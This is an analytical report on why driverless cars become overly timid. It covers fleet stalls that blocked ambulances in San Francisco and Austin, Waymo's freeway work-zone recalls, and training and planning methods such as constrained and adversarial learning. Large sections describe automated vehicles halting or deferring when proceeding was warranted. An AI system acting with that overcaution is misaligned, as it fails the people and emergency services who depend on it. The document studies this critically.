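When all the traffic slows down, roads become safer. In Nilsson's power model, based on changes to Swedish speed limits, injury crashes vary with roughly the square of average speed and fatal crashes with the fourth power. A 10% drop in average speed would mean about 19% fewer injury crashes and 34% fewer fatal ones. Elvik and colleagues updated the estimates in 2019 and found the relationship was still strong.

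A cautious car in city traffic gets some of this benefit, since it would hit a pedestrian or another car less hard. When other vehicles hit it from behind, the impacts are also mostly light. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 20% of the rear-end crashes in the federal reports were serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

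One slow car among fast ones, however, increases the difference in speed between itself and everyone else. If traffic in a motorway lane moves at 30 metres per second with ten cars per kilometre, another vehicle catches up with a car doing 28 metres per second every 50 seconds, and with a car doing 20 every 10 seconds. Each time, the driver behind has to notice and either brake or change lanes. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 23 metres to avoid hitting the car doing 20, and 120 metres if the car has stopped.

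Merging slowly has a similar cost. A car that joins the same lane at speed difference Δv and accelerates at a metres per second squared loses this much distance to the car behind before it reaches the speed of the traffic:

$$d=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}$$

A car that joins traffic moving at 30 metres per second loses distance to the car behind until it matches that speed. If it joins at 25 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it loses about 6 metres. If it hesitates on the slip road and joins at 15 metres per second, it loses about 56 metres. The hesitant car therefore needs a much larger gap unless the driver behind brakes or moves over, and a policy that slows down because of uncertainty about the gap can make that gap too small.

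Crash data can't yet show how often this happens to driverless cars. The 50 million miles in Teoh and colleagues' comparison include no freeway driving, and Waymo's own comparison covers only surface streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates for US freeways so that later comparisons can include freeway driving.

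## What happens when cautious driverless cars stop or always give way?

A driverless car that stops in the road can delay an ambulance or a bus without hitting anything, so crash counts don't include the harm. Officials have documented many such stops, although excessive caution explains only some of them. Cars that always give way may also create a problem that develops more gradually, because people who learn that a car will yield have less reason to yield to it. Waymo has tried to make its cars more assertive, but in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways after they repeatedly drove into work zones.

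### Waiting for an answer in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it should go, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave figures for that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, or almost two per car. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Not every stop happened at a dark signal, and the company attributes some to congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour.

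The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose far above normal and responses slowed, and about an hour later Waymo suspended its service. If requests arrive 20% faster than staff can answer them, a car that asks for help an hour into the surge will wait 12 minutes. Waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the queue's growth somewhat. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts the staff at 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

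So the immediate cause was a wait for remote help, which a cautious rule required. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. Its remedy is to tell the cars when an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often and cross "more decisively". That suggests the company now thinks many of the checks were unnecessary, which would make those checks timid by the earlier definition. But neither document reports how often a remote worker told a car not to go, so outsiders can't tell whether fewer checks would make the cars less safe.

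Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, put more of the blame on Waymo's operations. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he describes an "operational management failure" in handling so many requests at once. The two explanations are compatible, because Waymo had used the same rule in smaller power cuts without this result, and it became a serious problem only when hundreds of cars applied it on the same evening.

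San Francisco's transport agency described the consequences of stopped cars in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. A state law now requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

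The backlog doesn't explain every case. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way, more than two hours before the requests began to pile up. SFMTA also warns that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It found 42 reported incidents involving automated cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because city staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

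Cars that share the same software can all hesitate for the same reason at the same time, whereas an overcautious human driver usually holds up one street. Each stopped car also adds to the congestion around the others. The simulator tests described earlier control one ego vehicle at a time, so a policy could do well in all of them and still cause a fleet to stall. The tests also leave out remote staff, whose number determined how long many of these cars stood still.

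### Stops with other or unknown causes

Driverless cars were blocking San Francisco's streets well before the power cut. In the months before August 2023, when the state approved Waymo's commercial service, city officials documented dozens of unexpected stops that impeded traffic, according to Mexico Business News. The 2026 cases have various causes, and nobody has published a cause for some of them.

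On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people in central Austin, Texas. The Austin Chronicle reports that a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer got in and moved the car within two minutes of reaching it, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and officials concluded that the delay had not affected patient care. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars lined up at a nearby junction, with ambulances behind them. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff.

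Waymo gave officials a confidential account of that night, so the public doesn't know why the cars stood still. Austin's police have complained since 2023 that automated cars follow traffic lights more reliably than officers' gestures. If the software couldn't interpret the gestures, the underlying problem was perception, and caution determined only what the cars did next. A policy that stops whenever it can't interpret a scene will often stop in front of emergency crews, because their work creates such scenes.

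More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system malfunction", AP reports. Some passengers were stuck on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no reported injuries (Caixin Global, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes other passengers waiting for hours. Changing the driving policy would not have prevented the malfunction. But the suspected failure apparently triggered safety stops, which means that someone had chosen stopping as the safe response, a choice that makes sense on a quiet street but is dangerous on an expressway.

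Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a video from May 2026 in which a motorist sits behind two stationary Waymo cars through ten green lights. She reported being stuck for 50 minutes. It isn't clear whether the cars were waiting for help or had broken down.

A 2026 CNN investigation collected hundreds of incidents of many kinds from government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered in a collision with Waymo cars blocking a bike lane. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but a stop in front of an ambulance matters more than its share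 of rides suggests. A rate for long stops would help. Waymo already reports these stops to the state every quarter, but it claims the reports are confidential, and San Francisco has asked the state to reject that claim.

### When everyone knows that the car will yield

So far the harm has come from cars that stopped altogether. A car that keeps working but always gives way has a different problem, which Adam Millard-Ball analysed in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treats a street crossing as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but if neither gives way, both do badly, and the pedestrian does much worse. The pay-offs below have that structure, but the numbers are only illustrative.

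| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian +1, car 0 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car 0 | Pedestrian 0, car +1 |

Two outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. What the pedestrian expects the car to do decides which one occurs. If q is the chance that the car won't stop, stepping out is better than waiting when

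$$(1-q)\cdot 1-1000\,q>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } q<\frac{1}{1001}$$

Nearly all human drivers would brake for someone in the road, but one in a thousand might be drunk or looking at a phone, and that risk can be enough to keep a pedestrian on the kerb. A driverless car that reliably stops for people brings the risk close to zero, so the pedestrian has no reason to wait and the car has no way to make them give way. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could cross in front of such cars almost with impunity. He thought this could make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but he also expected the slower journeys to put people off using the cars.

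How much time the car loses depends on how busy the crossing is. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random, λ of them per second on average, and each steps out at once and blocks the car for T seconds. The car must then wait for T seconds in which nobody arrives. Its average wait is

$$W=\frac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{\lambda}-T$$

| Pedestrians per minute who step out | Average wait if each blocks the car for 5 seconds |
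|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds |
| 18 | 7 seconds |
| 36 | 27 seconds |
| 60 | 2 minutes 22 seconds |

If 36 pedestrians a minute reach the crossing and half of them hold back for cars, the car waits an average of 7 seconds. If they all learn that the car will stop, and none of them hold back, the average rises to 27 seconds. Real pedestrians tend to arrive in groups, which leaves longer gaps and shortens the wait. But pedestrians who take advantage of the car's caution should still delay it only a little on a quiet street and a great deal in a busy centre, where robotaxis get much of their business.

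The same reasoning applies to merging. A driver who closes a gap to keep an ordinary car from merging risks a collision if the other driver merges anyway. Closing the gap doesn't carry this risk if the other car always backs off. A policy trained against adversarial traffic may have learned to back off because its opponents kept closing gaps. If drivers discover this, they may start closing gaps too, and real traffic would come to resemble the training traffic.

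Over-conservatism is harder to define if human drivers adapt to driverless cars, because the traffic a car meets then depends partly on how it has driven. A timid policy could look reasonable after a few years because drivers had stopped making room for it, even though a firmer policy would have kept them cooperative. Neither log replay nor reactive traffic with a fixed driver model can show this effect, because the simulated drivers don't learn from one encounter to the next.

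Field experiments suggest that people adjust to driverless cars only somewhat. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and drove among pedestrians who believed the car was empty. Most people treated it much like any other car. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), by Soni, Reddy and colleagues, reports a larger effect from a small Dutch road test. Drivers pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a car presented as automated than in front of an ordinary one, and favourable information about the automated car made them bolder, as the game predicts. But both experiments were short, so they didn't test the argument's claim about what people learn from meeting the same cautious cars every day for months.

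### Waymo's more assertive cars

An operator can respond to both problems by making its cars less passive, as Waymo did in 2025. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes how a Waymo car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double line to get past, as most people would. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy streets. He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

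Passengers seem to have noticed changes in how Waymo's cars drive. One San Francisco resident used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown, after sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. She now thinks the cars manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver. Other people have seen less welcome new behaviour, including abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns, according to a radio interview in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). These anecdotes don't show how often either kind of behaviour occurs.

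Ludwick's explanation is still useful evidence because it comes from the company with the most driverless experience in the United States. It confirms that passivity was a problem on real streets and that an operator has commercial reasons to fix it. But the company described the new behaviour without saying what it had changed in training, so the case provides no evidence for or against adversarial traffic as a cause of the passivity.

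The power cut came within weeks of that article. The fleet had learned to go round delivery trucks but still waited at dark traffic lights, so making the cars less cautious in one situation evidently hadn't made them less cautious in the other.

### Freeways and closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly entered areas they should have avoided. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that after incidents in freeway work zones on 18 May, California restricted the company's freeway driving and Waymo took corrective steps. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more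 on 9 November, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 6 November a Waymo car also met a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. In a traffic break, police hold all traffic behind their patrol cars while someone clears debris from the road ahead. Potter describes a video of the encounter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car looked for a way round the stopped vehicles, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and then hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car eventually returned to the queue.

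California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and later recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, although it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Rivers reports that the company has no permanent fix yet and is keeping the cars off freeways. This very cautious rule makes some journeys longer without affecting any measure of how the cars drive.

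The published accounts don't establish that the assertiveness Waymo added in 2025 caused these incidents. That explanation fits the traffic break best. A car should go round a delivery truck that is blocking the lane but not round traffic that police are holding, and a car that can't tell the two apart will get one of them wrong. In the closed lanes, it seems more likely that the cars failed to recognise the closure. A car that doesn't detect that a lane is closed will drive along it at normal speed, however cautious its policy is about the hazards it does detect. More caution would help only if the car could detect that something was unusual.

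Waymo's other November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. In Austin, eight months earlier, the cars had made the opposite mistake, staying stopped while officers waved them on.

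The Austin Chronicle reports that by November 2025 Austin's school district had counted 19 occasions that school year when Waymo cars passed a stopped school bus. In one case, a pupil had crossed in front of the car moments earlier. Waymo updated its software, but the violations continued, and in November 2026 federal regulators began examining whether the update had failed. Making the fleet more hesitant might have prevented some of these violations, but it would probably also have left more cars stopped in front of ambulances.

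## What reduces timidity without giving up the safety gained?

Several changes to training or planning could make a car less timid, and each addresses a different cause. The most promising ones help the car tell hostile drivers from ordinary ones, so it can back off from the hostile ones and still merge in front of the rest. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few experiments take a policy that hostile traffic has made timid and test whether a remedy helps. Two recent methods for keeping adversarial training from degrading ordinary driving produced cars that resisted attacks far better but drove more slowly when nobody attacked.

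Removing unsolvable scenes and choosing a moderate adversary temperature, both covered earlier, reduce how often the training traffic leaves the car no safe option. The other remedies change the reward, the adversary, or what the car assumes and learns about other drivers.

### Paying more for progress

If a policy earns more by waiting than by going, the obvious fix is to raise the reward for going. In the merging example, with 110 points for a clean merge and a crash penalty of 100, waiting was better once the chance of a hostile driver passed 58%. Tripling every reward except the crash penalty raises that threshold to 89%.

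Tripling the rewards, however, has no effect against the pure worst case. A certain crash after 10 metres then earns 60 − 100 = −40 points, so the car still waits. If the rewards are more than five times as large, the crash earns more than zero, and the car merges even though it is certain to crash. No multiplier produces a car that merges in front of ordinary drivers and waits for hostile ones, because the policy never meets an ordinary driver when it trains against this adversary. A penalty for waiting has the same flaw.

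Multiplying the progress reward by five has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the crash penalty by five, since only their ratio matters. Either change is reasonable if the penalty was too high. But if the penalty was right and the training traffic was too hostile, the designer has fixed the wrong thing, and the car will take risks in ordinary traffic that the original penalty would have ruled out.

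### Capping crashes instead of pricing them

In constrained training, the designer sets the highest acceptable crash rate, d, and the policy collects as much return as it can without exceeding it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K(\pi)\le d$$

J is the expected return and K is the crash rate. Training algorithms usually handle the cap with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price per crash that the algorithm sets for itself. The policy learns to maximise J(π) − λ(K(π) − d), and after each update the algorithm adjusts the price:

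$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(K(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The step size α sets how fast λ, the penalty on crashes, changes. While the policy crashes more often than the cap allows, λ rises. When it crashes less often, λ falls and the policy can drive faster. Because λ adjusts during training, the designer doesn't have to guess how many metres of progress a crash is worth.

In the merging example, suppose the cap is one crash per 200 opportunities. If 1% of drivers are hostile, the best policy merges half the time, and λ settles at about 10,900 points. If every driver is hostile, the same cap allows only one merge per 200 opportunities. So a cap prevents timidity only if training measures crashes in something like ordinary traffic. A designer who also wants protection against hostile drivers could add a second, looser cap on crashes in hostile traffic.

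A strict cap is also hard to enforce because crashes are rare. If the cap is one crash per 100,000 merges and each update uses 1,000 merges, a policy exactly at the cap has no crashes in about 99 updates out of 100. The penalty weight on crashes drifts down during those updates and jumps when a crash occurs, so its current value is a poor guide to how safe the policy is.

A safety constraint need not make a car much slower. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, Wei and colleagues compared a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, with SAC-Lag, which adds a safety constraint. In ordinary traffic, SAC crashed in 10.8% of episodes and SAC-Lag in 3.7%, while SAC-Lag's average speed was only 1% lower. Crash rates varied so much between training runs that the difference in crashes may be due to chance.

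*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines constraints with adversarial training in a system called IGCARL, tested on the same kind of left turn. Its adversary slightly falsifies what the car observes about its own motion and the six nearest vehicles, rather than controlling the traffic, and earns a reward only when the car crashes. This training risks policy drift, in which a policy trained on false readings starts to respond badly to accurate ones.

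IGCARL counters drift with two constraints, each with its own multiplier. The first limits the estimated collision cost of the action the policy chooses from accurate readings. The second keeps the action it chooses from false readings close to that one. In one illustration, a car should brake at 5 metres per second squared but accelerates when the adversary alters its readings. With the second constraint, it still brakes, at 6 metres per second squared.

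With no attack, the IGCARL policy completed every turn without a crash. It averaged 12.57 metres per second, the lowest speed of the seven policies tested and about 4% below SAC-Lag, which also had no crashes. The lower speed therefore made no measurable difference to safety in ordinary traffic. Under the strongest attacks, IGCARL crashed in 13% of episodes, compared with 32% for DARRL, an earlier adversarial training method. IGCARL's success and crash rates add up to 100% in every condition, so it never got stuck.

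The first constraint may explain some of the lost speed. It uses the adversary's value network to estimate collision cost, and that network learned from drives under attack, so the constraint in effect caps crashes in hostile conditions. Fan and colleagues don't report how fast the policy drives without it, so this explanation is a guess.

### Giving the adversary fewer chances

A driving policy might become less cautious overall if its adversary in training can attack only occasionally rather than constantly. Similarly, trying several gaps can be worthwhile when at most one of the drivers is hostile.

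Wei and colleagues tried a version of this idea in CARRL, a January 2026 system from an overlapping team, again with false readings at a left turn. The adversary can act in at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps. They argue that defending against attacks at every step makes a policy needlessly cautious throughout the drive. They also reject a zero-sum game, partly because its adversary may waste attacks on speed or comfort. Their adversary seeks crashes instead, but it gains nothing by punishing needless waiting.

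The table compares each of the two systems with the same three alternatives. PPO here has neither constraints nor an adversary. In both papers, crash rates under attack are for perturbations of the same maximum size.

| Policy | Speed without attack, IGCARL paper (m/s) | Crashes under attack, IGCARL paper | Speed without attack, CARRL paper (m/s) | Crashes under attack, CARRL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
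| PPO | 13.05 | 99.0% | 12.97 | 87.3% |
| SAC-Lag | 13.12 | 92.3% | 12.68 | 50.5% |
| DARRL | 12.78 | 31.8% | 12.73 | 57.8% |
| IGCARL | 12.57 | 12.8% | – | – |
| CARRL | – | – | 10.98 | 4.4% |

CARRL greatly reduced crashes under attack, but without attacks it was 15% slower than PPO, and neither policy crashed. If the car will never meet such attacks, the CARRL policy is too cautious by this report's definition. Wei and colleagues describe the lower speed as a justified trade-off, but whether it is justified depends on how common attacks are. If one turn in 10,000 involved an attack this strong, CARRL would prevent about 0.8 crashes per 10,000 turns compared with PPO, but it would drive all 10,000 more slowly.

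Another test shows a clearer sign of timidity. When the adversary could attack at every step, CARRL crashed less often than a version trained against constant attacks, but it also completed fewer turns, so more of its episodes must have ended without either a completed turn or a crash. If the reported differences are percentage points, as the paper's headline figure is, these extra episodes made up about a third of the total.

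The version trained against constant attacks became reckless, whereas Wei and colleagues' argument implies it should have become needlessly cautious. They blame a shortage of unattacked driving in its training. CARRL avoids that shortage by drawing half of each training batch from unattacked steps. But the other half comes from attacked steps, which make up at most a sixth of the car's experience, so the policy trains on attacks far more often than they happen.

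CARRL also requires the policy to act similarly on true and false readings. A car that must choose one speed for a clear junction and a blocked one will tend to choose a low speed, which could explain some of the slowness. IGCARL has a similar requirement and no limit on the number of attacks, yet it lost less speed. Limiting the number of attacks evidently isn't enough to prevent timidity, at least when the attacks are on the car's readings.

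In hostile traffic, a designer can instead limit the adversary by giving the other drivers their own destinations. The deceived drivers described earlier still had destinations, and policies trained among them did well in ordinary traffic.

### Limiting what a driver must expect

Every worst-case method needs a decision about how badly other drivers may behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes that decision explicit. Its following rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes at up to b_front. The car behind is slow to notice and keeps accelerating at a for a response time ρ, then brakes at no less than b_own. If both start at speed v, the safe distance is

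$$d=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Take a speed of 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and own braking of 4. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, which makes 65.4 metres in all. If the car ahead brakes at 8, it stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. If it brakes at no more than 4, it takes 50 metres, and 15.4 metres is enough.

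| Hardest braking expected ahead (m/s²) | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Following time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.4 m | 0.8 s |
| 8 | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 10 | 45.4 m | 2.3 s |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

The assumed braking limit matters even more when merging, because the car needs a safe distance both in front and behind. If the driver behind needs the same distance, a car five metres long needs a gap of about 86 metres when it expects braking at 8 m/s², but only 36 metres when it expects at most 4 m/s². With no limit on assumed braking, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as already stopped, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They also reject the idea that a careful car may change lanes only when no other driver has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic in most societies.

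A smaller distance is safe only if the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed. If the rear car in this example keeps a gap of 15.4 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², they collide at a relative speed of about 12 metres per second. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², it stops with 2.6 metres to spare. Good brakes and a short response time can therefore reduce the gap a car needs without more favourable assumptions about other drivers.

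The IEEE 2846 standard applies similar reasoning to more situations, including crossings, oncoming traffic and road users hidden behind parked vehicles. For each situation, it lists the aspects of other road users' behaviour that a safety model must assume limits for, such as braking, sideways speed and response time. IEEE defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It suggests using the limits to choose test scenarios. A designer could also use them to restrict Ψ, the set of behaviours available to the adversary in training.

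The limits assumed for other road users' behaviour still need a source. When IEEE prepared its overview in 2022, it knew of only two such assumptions in regulation, one of them a German rule under which cars ahead are assumed to brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In the studies it reviewed, pedestrians at crossings walked at 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second on average, but the highest running speed was 12.4. A pedestrian three metres from the lane would reach it in two seconds at 1.5 metres per second and in about a quarter of a second at 12.4, so a car that always allowed for the higher speed could hardly drive on a street with a pavement.

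*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) derived limits from recorded traffic, so its assumptions reflect real behaviour, though recordings seldom capture the extremes.

According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the IEEE standard sets only a minimum and leaves refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard doesn't prescribe a conformity test or how the ego vehicle should behave, and that compliant vehicles may still be unsafe with each other. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope. A company could therefore follow the standard and still build a car that drives timidly or recklessly.

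### Why unlimited worst cases block merges

Forward reachability analysis applies no such limits. It computes every place another vehicle could be at each future moment, given only what that vehicle can physically do, and the planner avoids all of them.

Suppose cars drive 35 metres apart, and each could speed up or brake at 4 metres per second squared. After t seconds, each car could be up to 2t² metres ahead of or behind its expected position. After three seconds that is 18 metres either way, so the regions that neighbouring cars could occupy overlap and leave no free space in the lane. This analysis therefore rules out a merge that takes four seconds, even if the other drivers would make room.

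*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) explains that forward reachability is too conservative because it ignores the car's ability to see and respond to what the other driver does later, such as swerving. Backward reachability accounts for these responses. It works back from a collision to find every situation in which the other driver could force one whatever the car did, and the car needs to avoid only those situations. In lane-swapping tests with a full-scale car, Leung and colleagues used this method to restrict steering and braking only when the car came close to such a situation. The car avoided collisions even when the other car drove dangerously, and otherwise kept close to its planned path.

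But backward analysis still assumes the other driver might do anything physically possible. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 15 recorded encounters between two cars at a roundabout, all of which ended safely. The analysis flagged all 15 as unsafe, so a car using it would have taken evasive action every time.

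They then narrowed the range of behaviour the analysis allowed for. Limits based on a prediction of the other car's path reduced the false alarms to nine. A further version also used the other driver's recent acceleration to estimate whether that driver was inclined to lead or give way, and kept only the most probable responses, up to 90% of the total probability. This left four false alarms. But none of the encounters was dangerous, so the experiment can't show whether the narrower limits would miss a real threat, and the discarded 10% may include the responses a hostile driver would choose.

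With more cars, there may be no state in which safety is guaranteed. In an example from *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), adding a second human driver behind the automated car leaves no such state if both humans are hostile. Assuming that others obey the law reduces the number of movements the car must guard against. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), for instance, removes movements that would break a no-passing rule. This helps only as long as other drivers follow the rule.

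### Telling hostile drivers from ordinary ones

A car that can tell hostile drivers from others doesn't have to treat them all the same way. In the merging example with a crash penalty of 100, if 60% of drivers in training are hostile, a car that can't distinguish them does best to wait. Now suppose the car observes a signal, such as whether the other driver is already speeding up, that lets it identify each kind of driver correctly nine times out of ten.

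When the driver looks ordinary, the chance that they are hostile falls to 14%, and merging is worth 83 points. When the driver looks hostile, the chance rises to 93%, and the car should wait. In ordinary traffic, where 1% of drivers are hostile, a policy that follows this rule merges at 89% of opportunities. It crashes at one opportunity in 1,000, compared with one in 100 for a car that always merges. The policy keeps most of its progress and safety even though the training traffic was just as hostile as before.

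This works only if hostile drivers behave differently from normal ones early enough for the policy to respond. An adversary trained to lower the policy's return is rewarded for behaving normally until the car commits to a maneuver, and a policy trained against it will go back to treating every driver as hostile. Designers who want the policy to tell hostile drivers from normal ones may have to require the adversary to show some early sign of hostility.

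### Moving to find out

Sometimes other drivers give no sign of their intentions until the automated car acts, for example by edging towards the next lane to see whether the car behind drops back. In a simulation from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), an automated car that never probed provoked no reaction from the human driver behind, so it assumed that the driver wanted to go only as fast as the automated car.

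In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a planner that accounts for the car's influence on other drivers. They learned a reward function from human driving, and the planner used it to predict how a driver would respond to each possible move. Their car merged in front of the human, where a car that treats the human as a moving obstacle would merge behind, because the planner predicted that the human would brake. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the human to go first. Nobody had programmed these moves, and a user study suggested that such moves did change what people did. In related work, Sadigh and colleagues also rewarded the car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver, which gives it a reason to test how the driver responds.

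A planner can rely too much on its influence over other drivers. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, tested this in nuPlan with simulated drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative. Their planner samples many possible movements for the ego vehicle and uses a learned traffic model to generate several responses to each. It then favours movements with good progress and a low predicted chance of collision. A small assertive move often makes the other driver's intention clearer, which lowers the predicted risk of continuing, so the planner tends to make such moves without any special reward for them.

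They compared it with a planner that first predicts what the other drivers will do and then plans around them, and with three planners that account for some influence on other drivers but don't probe in this way.

| Measure | Probing planner | Predict, then plan | Three other planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed merges into the next lane | 75% | 37.5% | 56–63% |
| Collisions when merging from a ramp | 0% | 10% | 15–25% |
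| Average speed when merging from a ramp (m/s) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Deadlocks in left turns | 5% | 15% | 10–30% |

The planner that assumed no cooperation merged least often and was slowest from the ramp, yet it still crashed there. The other three merged more often but crashed more on the ramp, because they overestimated the chance that the approaching driver would yield. Only the probing planner both merged more often and crashed less. The samples are small, though. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, but the merge percentages fit 16, which would mean 12 completed merges against 6. Even with no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 14%.

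Probing has also worked in tests with physical model cars. In *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025), the cars had to find a friendly driver and merge within about 15 metres. Both probing planners succeeded in every trial, even though a person controlled when the other cars yielded and the planners' driver model didn't match that behaviour. A wrong guess by a model car does little harm, but on a motorway a probe could make the driver behind brake hard or swerve, and a driver who feels challenged might close the gap.

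### Plans with a way back

A probe is safer if the car has already planned what to do if the other driver doesn't yield. A branching plan, also called a contingency plan, starts with one movement and then continues differently for each response. Suppose again that 60% of drivers are hostile. Committing to the merge at once has an expected value of −4 points, so an ordinary planner waits. If the car can edge over, see how the driver responds and lose five points if it has to back off, the expected value is 0.4 × 110 − 0.6 × 5 = 41 points.

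*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) ran 100 randomly generated merges, and a planner that ignored its ability to react to later observations was overly conservative and aborted many of them. In one ramp merge from *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car whose planner sought information accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds, saw the other driver yield and merged in front, while the planners that didn't seek information merged behind. That was a single chosen example, and merging behind isn't timid if it adds little delay.

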